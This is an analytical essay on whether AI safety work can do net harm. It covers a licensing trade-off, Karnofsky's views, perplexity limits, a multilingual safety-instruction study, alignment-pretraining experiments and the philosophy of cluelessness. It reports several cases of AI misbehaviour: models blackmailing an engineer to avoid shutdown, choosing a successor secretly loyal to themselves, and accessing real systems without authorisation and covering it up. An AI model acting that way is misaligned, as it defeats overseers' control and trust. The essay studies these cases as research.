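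### The number that decides the direction

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the two-company licence cuts the risk of losing control of AI by a tenth and adds one percentage point to the risk of a power grab. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the licence helps when the original risk of losing control is above 10%, because a tenth of that risk is then more than one point.

| Loss-of-control risk without the licence | Risk removed | Risk added | Offset ratio |
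|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 points | 1 point | 0.2 |
| 18% | 1.8 points | 1 point | 0.6 |
| 10% | 1 point | 1 point | 1 |
| 5% | 0.5 points | 1 point | 2 |
| 0.1% | 0.01 points | 1 point | 100 |

Wiblin told Toner that similarly well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in two. The licence removes five times as much risk as it creates if the chance is one in two, but creates a hundred times as much as it removes if the chance is one in 1,000. The estimates of AI catastrophe that McAleese gathered are less extreme, but they also fall on both sides of the 10% break-even point. The licence would reduce overall risk at the 18% average from one expert survey, increase it at the 5% median from another, and leave it unchanged at Toby Ord's estimate of 10%.

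Habryka and Christiano disagreed about what human feedback had done, but two people can agree about everything the licence does and still disagree about whether it helps, because one of them thinks there is more danger for it to remove.

Someone who can't tell which experts are right can still average their estimates. If she thinks 50% and 0.1% are equally likely to be correct, her own estimate is about 25%, and the licence is clearly worth having. She should support it if she gives the pessimists more than about a 20% chance of being right. She should use an ordinary average because the benefit is proportional to the risk. The geometric mean is about 2.2%, and using it would lead her to wrongly reject the licence.

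The other numbers are just as uncertain. If a dictatorship would be only half as bad as losing control to AI, the break-even risk falls to 5%. If the licence adds three points of power-grab risk instead of one, the break-even risk rises to 30%. The inputs are probably also linked, since a coup that relies on AI works only if the AI obeys. People who expect AI to be easy to control therefore have some reason to worry more about who controls it, which would widen the disagreement between the two camps. *Quotes*, a forum post with excerpts from both interviews, questions whether anyone can weigh such effects precisely enough without making an arbitrary judgment. That doubt applies to many trade-offs besides this one.

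### Closer than 51 to 49

Wiblin asked Karnofsky whether people can now be reasonably confident that a well-defined safety project will help. Wiblin himself thought it overwhelmingly likely that a given piece of work would make no difference. If work on alignment, security or the inner workings of models did make a difference, he thought there was about a 60% chance that, looking back in 20 to 50 years, it would have helped rather than hurt.

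Karnofsky accepted that 60/40 could be reasonable for people with narrow aims. But most people who go into AI safety hope to improve the whole future of humanity, and for them he thought the balance was "worse than 51/49". If good and bad effects are the same size, a 60/40 project has an offset ratio of 0.67 and an expected gain of 20% of the size of the effect. A 51/49 project has an offset ratio of 0.96 and an expected gain of only 2%, so its effects must be ten times as large to produce the same expected gain.

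Karnofsky used alignment research as an example because it seems so clearly good. A promising technique might fail after drawing researchers away from an approach that would have worked. Wiblin had brought up power grabs, and Karnofsky agreed that a technique that does work might help a malicious group direct its AI. He also listed false security and the possibility that the results would influence policy. If alignment looks easy, for example, a government may see less reason to restrict who builds AI.

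This effect on policy is central to his case. He thinks most things that affect policy make power more or less centralised, and that almost everything in AI affects policy a little. Since he can't say which direction is better, he concludes that most of this work has a nearly 50% chance of doing more harm than good.

The argument is too quick, because a project can lower the risk overall even if its side effects are as likely to raise the risk as to lower it. Suppose a project directly lowers the risk by one point, and its effect on policy is equally likely to add or remove 0.3 points. The project then lowers the risk either way. For a project to be about as likely to raise the risk as to lower it, the side effects usually have to be larger than the direct effect. That may be true of an essay on AI policy, but it seems less likely for a patch that stops one company's model from leaking.

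Karnofsky also expects, from experience, that people will go on overestimating how reliably their work helps, because whenever he returns to a project he finds new reasons why it might be good or bad. This is a good reason to distrust a confident 90/10 estimate. It doesn't show that the true figure is 51/49, because some of the considerations people have missed will count in a project's favour.

Wiblin found the conclusion harsh. He said that if every kind of safety work doubled in size, it would be odd to think the result had only a 51% chance of being good. Karnofsky agreed, because noise falls as the sample grows. With 1,000 independent projects of equal size, each 51% likely to help, the helpful ones have about a 73% chance of outnumbering the harmful ones. With 10,000, the chance is about 98%.

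That calculation holds only if the projects fail for unrelated reasons. If ten thousand people all push for fewer AI companies, and fewer companies turn out to be worse, they will all be wrong. A field that splits its effort between controlling AI and preventing power grabs has some protection against this, though its members may spend part of their time undoing each other's work.

Karnofsky still recommends AI safety as a career and thinks it is probably the most important cause to work on. But he doesn't think it is more important than other causes by several orders of magnitude, partly because it is so uncertain whether the work helps or does harm.

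### Measures that lower both risks

The licence forces a choice between the two risks because it controls AI by reducing the number of people who have it. Other measures don't do that, and Karnofsky himself said that some things reduce both risks.

His best example is protection against sabotage. He imagines ten AI companies with similar models. If three make their models impossible to steal, the world gains little, because a thief can go to the other seven. But if attackers plant hidden instructions in the models of seven companies, the other three companies' models, which still behave as they should, are very valuable. So each company that protects itself against sabotage adds something, even if the others do nothing. The same protection can work against a human who wants a model to be secretly loyal to him and against an AI that tampers with its successors. It doesn't require a government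 to close any companies.

Protecting AI systems better against sabotage could also backfire. Researchers connected with the Center for AI Safety have suggested that the United States and China might avoid a military AI race because each would fear that the other had sabotaged its systems. Wiblin asked whether better protection would remove a useful deterrent. Karnofsky answered that frightened governments might race anyway, each expecting the other to take the chance. He also thought that if AI arrives soon, everyone will still be fairly vulnerable to sabotage, so modestly better protection wouldn't remove much of the deterrent.

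Researchers who study power grabs have suggested other remedies of this kind. In The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Tom Davidson describes three ways AI could enable a coup. AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader or secretly loyal to someone, or a small group could have exclusive access to the best ones. He proposes integrity checks on the systems, transparency requirements, and shared control of military AI. Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought told Qureshi she was excited about making sure several branches of government have access to the best AI systems.

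These remedies can accompany a measure that concentrates power. If a transparency law removed three quarters of the power-grab risk that the two-company licence adds, the added risk would fall from 1 percentage point to 0.25, and the break-even loss-of-control risk would fall from 10% to 2.5%. The licence would then be a good idea at every loss-of-control risk in the surveys, though still not at 0.1%. The remedies have drawbacks too. For instance, giving courts and legislatures the most powerful systems gives thieves more places to steal them from. But the trade-off is often much better with the remedies than with the licence alone.

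### Campaigns that divide people

Political campaigns for AI safety can create opponents as well as supporters. Karnofsky thinks this is a bigger problem in AI than in global health, where almost everyone wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases. Whatever someone wants for AI, a coalition usually wants the opposite. He has also heard many stories of people who do good safety work but annoy somebody important.

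Suppose that a safety law needs the support of two parties, and each is independently 50% likely to support it. The law then has a 25% chance of passing. A campaign makes the law popular with one party and unpopular with the other, changing their chances of support to 80% and 20%. The average is still 50%, but the law's chance of passing has fallen to 16%. If either party could pass the law alone when in power, and each was equally likely to win, the law's chance of passing would be 50% both before and after the campaign.

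A campaign for a worldwide halt, such as MIRI's, is especially vulnerable to this because it needs agreement across countries as well as parties. But laws rarely pass without a campaign. Karnofsky's stories don't show how often campaigners do more harm than good, and they are a better reason to choose messengers carefully than to keep quiet.

### Near misses and the welfare of AI

Partial success at alignment could be more dangerous than failure, because some outcomes might be worse than extinction. An AI with no interest in people might kill them all quite quickly, but one that understands human values in detail and gets one of them badly wrong might keep people alive in terrible conditions.

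A small example of this mistake happened in 2019, when OpenAI researchers accidentally reversed the score they were using to train a version of GPT-2, a language model. The training ran while the people in charge were asleep. The model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text, the kind its human raters had marked as worst.

A rare outcome like this could cancel out a research project's benefits. Suppose a good future is worth 100, extinction 0, and a future of vast suffering −1,000. Without the project, a good future and extinction each have a 50% chance, so the expected value is 50. The project raises the chance of a good future to 60% but creates a 1% chance of vast suffering, leaving a 39% chance of extinction. The expected value is then 60 − 10, which is still 50.

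The result depends on the 1% and the −1,000, and people disagree sharply about both. Researchers can also work on preventing the near miss itself, for example by designing systems in which a single error can't reverse a goal. That work seems unlikely to increase the risk of vast suffering. Karnofsky thinks a human who took over the world might be more likely than an AI to inflict suffering on purpose, which gives people whose main concern is suffering another reason to oppose concentrated power.

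Controlling AI systems could also harm the systems themselves. Nobody knows whether they have experiences that matter morally, but companies run them in enormous numbers. If a company controls ten million copies of a model in a way that has a 1% chance of making them miserable, the expected number made miserable is 100,000. Karnofsky suggested that people might perfect ways to keep AI systems "completely under our thumb" and only later realise that the systems were better than their owners.

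Some ways of looking after AI systems barely reduce human control over them, such as letting models leave conversations and studying what they prefer, which are both on Karnofsky's list of promising projects. Welfare and control would conflict if looking after AI systems required giving them freedom that they might use against people. The right choice would then again depend on how likely a takeover was.

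### A limit on how well AI predicts text

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed a safety measure that critics expect to move risk from one part of AI development to another. The proposal concerns pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, before any reinforcement learning. It would limit AI by a measure of this stage called perplexity, which is

e^(−average of ln p),

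where p is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Lower is better. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, the pretraining loss.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for perplexity as a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and published the company's own figures, which he acknowledged would help competitors. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested perplexity as the shared measure. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman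 did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Jared Kaplan, who worked on the scaling laws at OpenAI and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki's article on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called the article valuable, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate, but saw three drawbacks in using the measure as a limit.

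Loss doesn't measure what models learn after pretraining. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives Kaplan's examples. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than another OpenAI model, o3, but scored 137 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability, while o3 scored 149. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. A company can also easily game the limit by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable.

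Kaplan's third point is that if companies can't improve pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this kind of training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also concerned that companies could use the delay to find better ways to train models.

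The harm depends on how much of the lost progress companies could recover and how risky the recovered progress is. If capability gained through reinforcement learning is twice as risky as the same gain from pretraining, the limit does net harm once companies recover more than half of the progress they lose. They could probably recover a lot. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining score barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved enormously.

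Pretraining has since become more important again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it had from 2022 to 2025. Companies would find it harder to replace such fast progress, so a limit might slow them more now than it would have in 2024. Mowshowitz thought the measure highly useful, but complained that it misses at least half the picture and is hard to compare between companies.

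The two companies' positions are closer than the argument suggests. Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss and other measurements, and Kaplan wants to add a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Those additions would close the loophole that pushes companies towards reinforcement learning, if the new measures are harder to game than loss.

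A shared limit would also let companies that are behind catch up while the leaders waited. That would make it harder for any one company to dominate, but more companies would have systems near the limit. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the OpenAI statement that contains the proposal, Altman and Brockman write that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". But whoever enforced the limit would also have a good deal of power, because they would have to be able to inspect the companies and stop them.

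## Safety training that makes a model behave worse

Most of the harms discussed so far depend on how companies, governments or voters react to safety work. A safety measure could also do harm directly, by making a model behave worse. This is much easier to test, because researchers can compare the same model with and without the measure. The version of GPT-2 that learned to write obscene text did so because of a programming mistake, but the experiments below mostly test whether a model can get worse when everything works as designed.

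### Safety instructions in sixteen languages

Hiroki Fukui, a Japanese psychiatrist who treats sex offenders, had often seen patients learn to talk about remorse without changing their behaviour. He suspected that language models might do something similar. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026), named after the medical term for harm caused by treatment, reports four studies with 1,584 simulations across 16 languages and three families of models. He registered his hypotheses in advance for the last three studies but not for the first, which produced the most dramatic result.

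In each simulation, ten copies of a model played characters confined to a residential facility. They talked for 15 rounds while the people in charge made worse and worse demands, including sexual confessions, forced sexual contact and a vote on whom to expel into freezing weather. Fukui gave some copies an extra instruction, always in English, to respect human dignity, refuse to produce harmful content and resist group pressure, and he varied how many received it. He tested safety instructions rather than safety training, since he didn't retrain the models.

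His main measure is an index of "collective pathology":

z(private thoughts) + z(sexual content) − z(protective remarks),

where z is the number of standard deviations above or below the average. A program counted keywords for the last two, and for the first it counted the brackets and asterisks that mark a character's private thoughts. A higher score is supposed to be worse.

The first study used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In English, the average score fell from 1.27 when no copy had the instruction to −1.22 when all ten did. In Japanese, it rose from −0.52 to 1.00. Each average comes from only 15 simulations. A difference as big as the Japanese one would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

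Fukui's explanation is that about 89% of the protective remarks in Japanese appealed to group harmony, compared with 41% in English. He thinks such remarks smooth things over without confronting anyone. But the share in Japanese was also 89% when no copy had the instruction, so the instruction didn't change what kind of protection the characters offered. When all ten copies had it, the Japanese groups behaved better by one measure, with characters refusing the demand for forced sexual contact 74% of the time, compared with 37% in English.

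The second study tested the instruction on Llama in 16 languages. Fukui sorted the languages by whether the score rose or fell in a first batch of runs. It rose in Dutch, Italian, French, Japanese, Arabic, Thai, Chinese and Korean, and fell in English, Swedish, German, Polish, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Portuguese. The instruction clearly lowered the score across the second group. In the first group, the average rise was small enough to be due to chance. Even at face value, it was only about 40% as large as the fall in the second group, which gives an offset ratio of 0.4 if all the languages matter equally.

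The instruction had similar effects on sexual content and protective remarks in both groups. The groups differed reliably only in how many private thoughts the characters had. Fukui treats these thoughts as a sign of withdrawal, like that of a patient who stops contributing to group therapy. But a character who has private misgivings about a coercive demand isn't obviously behaving worse than one who has none, so the difference is weak evidence that the instruction did harm.

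In the third study, Fukui tried to fix the Japanese problem by also telling the copies to address one another by name. They used names more often, but the score got slightly worse, again by no more than chance could explain.

The fourth study does the most to limit the claim. Fukui gave the original instruction to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. In English, the score fell for both, but the change was statistically significant only for GPT-4o-mini. In Japanese, it fell slightly for both, but not significantly. The reversal had therefore appeared in only one of the three models, Llama. Fukui concedes that Llama may just have had trouble with an English instruction in a Japanese conversation. He never tested a Japanese version.

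Companies often use English instructions for chatbots that talk to customers in other languages, and they increasingly have groups of AI agents work together. But these agents rarely role-play a hostage situation, and counting keywords can't show whether anyone would have been harmed. The study gives the nonprofit good reason to test its toolkit in Japanese before offering it to Japanese companies, but little reason to withdraw it.

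### Writing about dangerous AI

Written warnings about AI might make it more dangerous. Language models learn from web text, which includes science fiction about murderous computers and technical papers on how an AI might deceive its makers. A model trained on enough of this might learn that AI assistants scheme, and then scheme when told that it is an AI assistant.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, they replaced most of the text about AI, about 9% of the total, with other text. Others learned from ordinary text plus invented articles, papers and stories about an AI in a high-stakes situation. The AI behaved badly in the documents given to some of these models and well in those given to others. These documents made up about 1% of the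 text when the team added them throughout training.

The team then gave each model thousands of questions with two possible answers. In one, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. About two thirds of the questions described situations that also appeared in the invented documents. The rest described new situations, so the team could check whether any effect carried over to them.

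The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned answer. The last column gives the results for the familiar situations after the team had also trained the models to be helpful and safe chatbots.

| Text used in pretraining | Familiar situations | New situations | After chatbot training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
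| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Bad examples added at the end | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
| Good examples added at the end | 1% | 1% | 15% |

Removing text about AI from the training data cut misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, so ordinary writing about AI seems to have made these models worse. Bad examples spread throughout training had a small effect in familiar situations and none in new ones. Good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to new situations.

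This is only indirect evidence about safety researchers' writing, because the filter also removed news, fiction and general discussion of AI. Nobody knows how much of the 14-point difference came from safety research. Many of the good examples described an AI that considered doing something harmful and decided against it, so text could describe the danger without making the models worse. A developer who worries about gloomy text can add good examples instead of asking people to stop publishing warnings. Adding them in this experiment lowered average scores on seven capability tests by two to four percentage points.

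Good examples didn't protect the models against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.

### Whether later training removes the effect

Companies train a chatbot further after pretraining, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, and this may remove some of the habits the model picked up earlier. In the last column of the table, the gap between the ordinary model and the filtered one is 4 points, down from 14, though it is still about 10 points when the prompt tells the models they are AI assistants.

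The model with bad examples throughout even ended up with a lower rate of bad behaviour than the ordinary one, at 27% compared with 35%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in later training. If so, some warnings about AI could make models safer. But bad examples added at the end of pretraining left the rate at 46%, and good examples kept most of their benefit. Later training weakened the effects but didn't reliably remove them.

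The best evidence for the opposing view is probably OLMo 3, another model of about the same size. After its developers' full training, which included none of the invented documents, it chose the misaligned answer only 15% of the time, nearly as good as the model with good examples throughout. Tice and colleagues had copied much of OLMo 3's chatbot training but left out its final stage of reinforcement learning. OLMo 3 was also pretrained on different text, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

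Leading companies train much larger models and do far more of this later training, which might weaken the effect further. Tice and colleagues trained only one model for each mixture of text, so they can't tell how much of a gap as small as four points was due to chance.

Anthropic thinks the effect is real in its own models. In 2025 it reported that models from several companies sometimes took drastic action in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), the company now attributes this behavior mainly to web text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. This is the company's diagnosis of its own product, not a controlled comparison, though Anthropic also seems to have fixed the problem.

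### Training that carries over

Anthropic's post *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of trials, while every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the same test. A perfect score would mean little if Anthropic had just trained the models on the test. The technical report behind the post, also titled *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), examines which kinds of training carry over to different situations.

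Training on dilemmas much like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people who face ethical dilemmas worked better. In one such dilemma, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight. Nobody threatens the model in these conversations, but its own misbehaviour on the blackmail test fell to about zero. Documents about the principles that Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did stories about AIs that behave well. Such stories had helped much less with the small models that Tice and colleagues trained.

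Giving reasons seems to matter too. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on examples of good behaviour cut the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, and adding ethical reasoning to the same examples cut it to 3%. The advice conversations worked as well as a set of test-like examples that contained nearly 30 times as much text.

Jack Lindsey, who studies the inner workings of models at Anthropic, is less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up things they weren't allowed to do.

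Training that generalises poorly fails to help in some situations, which is different from doing harm. If it stops a model from blackmailing engineers but leaves it just as likely to break into computers, the model is still safer. Evidence of harm would be a model behaving worse with the training than without it. Fukui's Japanese result for Llama meets that standard if one accepts his index, but his average for the eight languages does not. The bad examples that Tice and colleagues added at the end of pretraining also did harm, but they were designed to, and no safety project would use them that way.

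Useless training can still do indirect harm if it gives a company a false sense of security. Penalising bad behaviour can also hide it instead of removing it.

### From test scores to survival odds

Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes a project in which Claude trained other models to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as violating people's privacy. Claude improved the models' test scores for all ten without making the models less capable. Anthropic warned that such tests are "only proxies for real-world misalignment", and it had not checked whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

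Three days later, the company published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026), about incidents during tests of hacking ability. In three, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In a fourth, which the UK AI Security Institute reported, Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately switched off the models' hacking safeguards, and in the first three cases a configuration error had given the models internet access. But Anthropic also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 long after it stopped its models from resorting to blackmail in the test, so success on that test hadn't ruled out other serious misbehaviour.

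A perfect score can't rule out the behaviour being tested for. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, because a model with that rate has roughly a 5% chance of passing them all. At that rate, it would misbehave about 3,000 times in a million similar situations. The 0.3% limit applies only to the tested model and to situations like those in the test. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger wrote that most current language models seemed pretty well aligned but that he was still very worried about future ones.

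Like the trials of prison visits, experiments on models can detect harm that nobody predicted. Fukui hadn't expected his instruction to have opposite effects in English and Japanese. An experiment on the nonprofit's toolkit could improve the estimate of how much it helps chatbots behave better, and might reveal that the toolkit makes some models behave worse. But the experiment couldn't measure how much the toolkit speeds up AI development or brings releases forward, and those two effects could still outweigh the benefit.

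## Whether unknown effects leave the direction undetermined

Faster development and earlier release are side effects that somebody has thought of. The toolkit will also have effects that nobody has thought of, and premise 2 of the nonprofit's argument covers those too. Some philosophers think that such effects leave the direction of a project's total effect undetermined. If they are right, neither the nonprofit nor its critics have grounds for saying whether the toolkit does good or harm overall.

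They call this predicament cluelessness. Someone is clueless about two actions if she has no justified view on which has better total consequences, counting everyone the actions will ever affect.

### Effects that nobody could foresee

Johann Kühberger, music director at the cathedral in Passau, Germany, told his successor that as a boy he had saved Adolf Hitler, then also a boy, from drowning in the Danube. Mogensen (2019) retells the story in *Maximal cluelessness* as a dramatic case of a good deed with terrible consequences.

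In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman argued that unpredictable consequences on this scale are normal, because so much of what people do affects who will be born. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) sets out his argument. An action that changes who is born has effects through everything those people and their descendants do, for the rest of history. People can foresee only a tiny part of these effects. Lenman was arguing against consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best actual consequences. On that view, he argued, people can hardly tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, since the Holocaust also changed who was born afterwards. He thought this was absurd and concluded that consequentialism is false.

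Greaves points out in *Cluelessness* (2016) that it takes very little to change who is born. Someone who stops to help an old lady across the road delays them both, and they then delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. Greaves argues that such effects don't die away like ripples on a pond, as earlier philosophers had hoped, because a different child lives a different life and has different descendants.

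The good and bad effects are also unlikely to cancel out. Suppose a good deed saves one life and has 10,000 independent later effects, each equally likely to save a life or cause a death. On average, the later effects will add up to a net gain or loss of about 80 lives, far more than the one life saved at first. The deed has only about a 50.4% chance of doing more good than harm.

But its expected value is still one life, because each later effect adds zero on average. Greaves thinks this solves the problem in cases like the old lady's. Helping her could lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but it's equally plausible that not helping her would. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness, because the unforeseeable effects could follow equally easily from either action, in exactly parallel ways. Nobody knows which action will turn out better, but the foreseeable effects still determine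 which is better in expectation.

Greaves's solution relies on the principle of indifference, which tells people to give possibilities equal probabilities when they have no more reason to believe one than another. Lenman rejected this principle, and applying it everywhere does lead to contradictions. If you know only that a book's cover has a single colour, the chance that it is red seems to be one half if you list two possibilities (red or not red), but one tenth if you list ten colours. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be right, because doctors and statisticians use one whenever they interpret a medical trial. Elinor Mason, in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), argued that nobody can defend the principle independently, but that giving it up would mean giving up practical reasoning. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction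 between simple cases and harder ones doesn't hold.

Releasing the toolkit will change who meets whom at a few software companies and so, eventually, who is born. Greaves seems right that this is no reason to hesitate. Chappell argues in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a reply to Lenman, that considerations nobody knows anything about do not change the strength of the case for saving a child's life.

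### Reasons on both sides

Greaves thinks other cases are much harder. She calls a choice between two actions a case of complex cluelessness if it meets three conditions:

1. There are some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of the first action would tend to be substantially better.
2. There are some reasons to think that those of the second would tend to be substantially better.
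3. It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her example is a charity that gives away bednets to protect children from malaria. Charity evaluators count the young lives it saves. But saving children also affects the size of the population, and it isn't clear in which direction. More children survive, but parents who expect their children to survive tend to have fewer of them. Mogensen cites some studies that find the fall in births offsets the lives saved, and others that find it doesn't. A larger population puts more strain on nature but may also produce more inventors. Foreign donors who pay for bednets may also make governments less likely to provide decent health care themselves.

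The principle of indifference doesn't help here, because the arguments on each side aren't symmetrical. For example, arguments that the world has too many people concern quite different things from arguments that it has too few. Inconclusive arguments alone don't justify putting the odds at 50:50.

The toolkit is a complex case too. Better-behaved chatbots may weaken support for regulation by making voters relax about AI, or strengthen it by showing legislators that companies can follow strict rules. Both arguments are plausible, and nobody has a good way to compare them.

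Greaves was tentative about how much this matters. She noted that choosing a degree, taking a job and having children have the same structure, yet most people make such decisions without much distress. She also allowed that the sceptic might be right that a rational person should just settle on her own probabilities and act on them.

### Ranges in place of single numbers

People who find it arbitrary to settle on one number can use imprecise probabilities, which are sets of probability assignments. *A note against the maximality rule* gives the example of someone who puts the probability that a pause in AI development would lower existential risk at anywhere from 0.45 to 0.65. She thinks the evidence doesn't favour any number in that range over the others, including the midpoint of 0.55.

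The expected value is then also a set of numbers. Suppose a pause either lowers the risk by one percentage point, with probability p, or raises it by one point. The expected reduction is 2p − 1 points, which runs from −0.1 to +0.3 over her range of values for p.

She needs a rule for choosing between options. The most important one in this debate is maximality, under which one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability assignment in the set. A pause is then neither better nor worse than no pause, because some assignments favour a pause and others favour no pause. If her range were 0.52 to 0.65, every assignment would favour the pause, so it would be better.

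Two options that are neither better nor worse than each other under maximality needn't be equally good. If they were, any small improvement to one would make it the better option. Suppose the pause had a side benefit certain to lower the risk by another 0.01 points. The expected reduction would then range from −0.09 to +0.31, and she still couldn't rank the options. Philosophers call such options incomparable.

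Options can still be comparable when their ranges overlap. The nonprofit could release its toolkit with or without a bug that does a little extra harm under every assignment. The total value of each version might range from very bad to very good, but the version without the bug is better under every assignment, so maximality rules out the other. Someone can therefore be clueless about whether to release the toolkit and still know which version to release.

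Mogensen applied maximality to the choice between donating to the Make-A-Wish Foundation and the Against Malaria Foundation, which most donors interested in effectiveness find easy. Make-A-Wish spends about $7,500 on average to give a seriously ill child a memorable experience, and a 2018 estimate put the cost of saving a young child's life through the Against Malaria Foundation at about $4,500. Mogensen argues that any difference in total value comes almost entirely from the long-run future. By one calculation he cites, cutting the risk of human extinction by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth more than a billion lives. If anyone can reasonably believe that bednets raise the risk by even that much, some assignment in the set favours Make-A-Wish, and by maximality neither donation is better.

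He admits that he can't prove the set has to be that wide. He cites a counterexample to the rule that a person's probabilities should cover every chance her evidence leaves open. A coin is drawn from an urn that contains coins of every possible bias, and each coin biased towards heads is matched by one equally biased towards tails. The drawn coin's chance of heads could be anything, yet the right probability for heads is exactly one half. His argument therefore rests on an intuition about how little anyone knows, and he thinks that those who don't share it should have to say why. He expects a similar problem for projects that aim to prevent extinction, because there is hardly any evidence on how well they work. He is still inclined to believe the usual conclusions about which charities do the most good, but he doesn't know how to defend them.

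Maximality has a well-known flaw, which Mogensen acknowledges. Suppose you put a candidate's chance of winning an election at anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. One bet pays $15 if she loses and costs you $10 if she wins, and a second pays $15 if she wins and costs you $10 if she loses. The expected value of each bet runs from −$5 to +$10, so the rule allows you to turn down both, one after the other, even though taking both guarantees you $5. Mogensen thinks the rival rules have equally serious faults.

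*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* objects that maximality relies on a sharp boundary between reasonable and unreasonable probabilities, when no such boundary exists. Under maximality, a single probability at the extreme of the reasonable set can prevent a verdict. If the lowest reasonable probability that a pause would help is 0.49, maximality gives no answer, and if it is 0.51, the pause is better. Nobody can draw the boundary that finely, so in close cases the result depends on an arbitrary choice, which imprecise probabilities are supposed to avoid.

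### The unawareness argument

Unawareness means not having thought of some of the possibilities that matter to a decision. DiGiovanni (2026), in a post also titled *Cluelessness*, uses it to argue for a much broader conclusion than Greaves's. His argument has three premises:

1. The normative premise: to justify preferring one action for its total consequences, you must expect that an idealised version of yourself would give it the higher expected value. This ideal self can work through every possible consequence of each action.
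2. The conceptual premise: if your understanding of the possible consequences is coarse enough, you have no good argument that your ideal self would rate one action above the other, or rate them as equal.
3. The empirical premise: our understanding of the total consequences of any action we could take is in fact that coarse.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other on the basis of its total consequences for everyone. DiGiovanni thinks people can still be guided by honesty, compassion and their other values, so he doesn't conclude that nothing matters. He also accepts that there are reasons for and against each action, and denies only that anyone can tell which reasons outweigh the others.

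The normative premise doesn't require anyone to know what the ideal self would conclude, because "expect" can mean a rough, informal weighing. If you have exactly as much reason to think that the ideal figure is 5 as that it is −5, and likewise for every other number and its negative, you should expect zero.

The conceptual premise depends on what people care about. A die can come to rest in more positions than anyone could describe, but a gambler cares only about the number on top. Someone who cares about the welfare of everyone who will ever live can't ignore such details. "A misaligned AI takes over" covers futures with trillions of happy digital minds, trillions of miserable ones, or nobody at all. To give that phrase a single value, this person would have to average over possibilities they have never imagined, and many different averages would be equally easy to defend.

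DiGiovanni's replacement for ordinary expected value tries to account for this. You list the possibilities you have thought of and add a category for everything else. Then you divide each into more specific versions and give every version a value. Since you can't say exactly how likely each version is, you use a set of probability assignments, which gives each action a set of expected values. You then compare the actions by maximality.

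Dividing the possibilities more finely doesn't remove the problem. You could sort every future by features such as how hard alignment is, how many companies build advanced AI, and whether the public sympathises with AI systems. But ten yes-or-no features would give 1,024 categories, and you would still have to weigh good scenarios against bad ones within each category.

### Two conditions for a robustly good project

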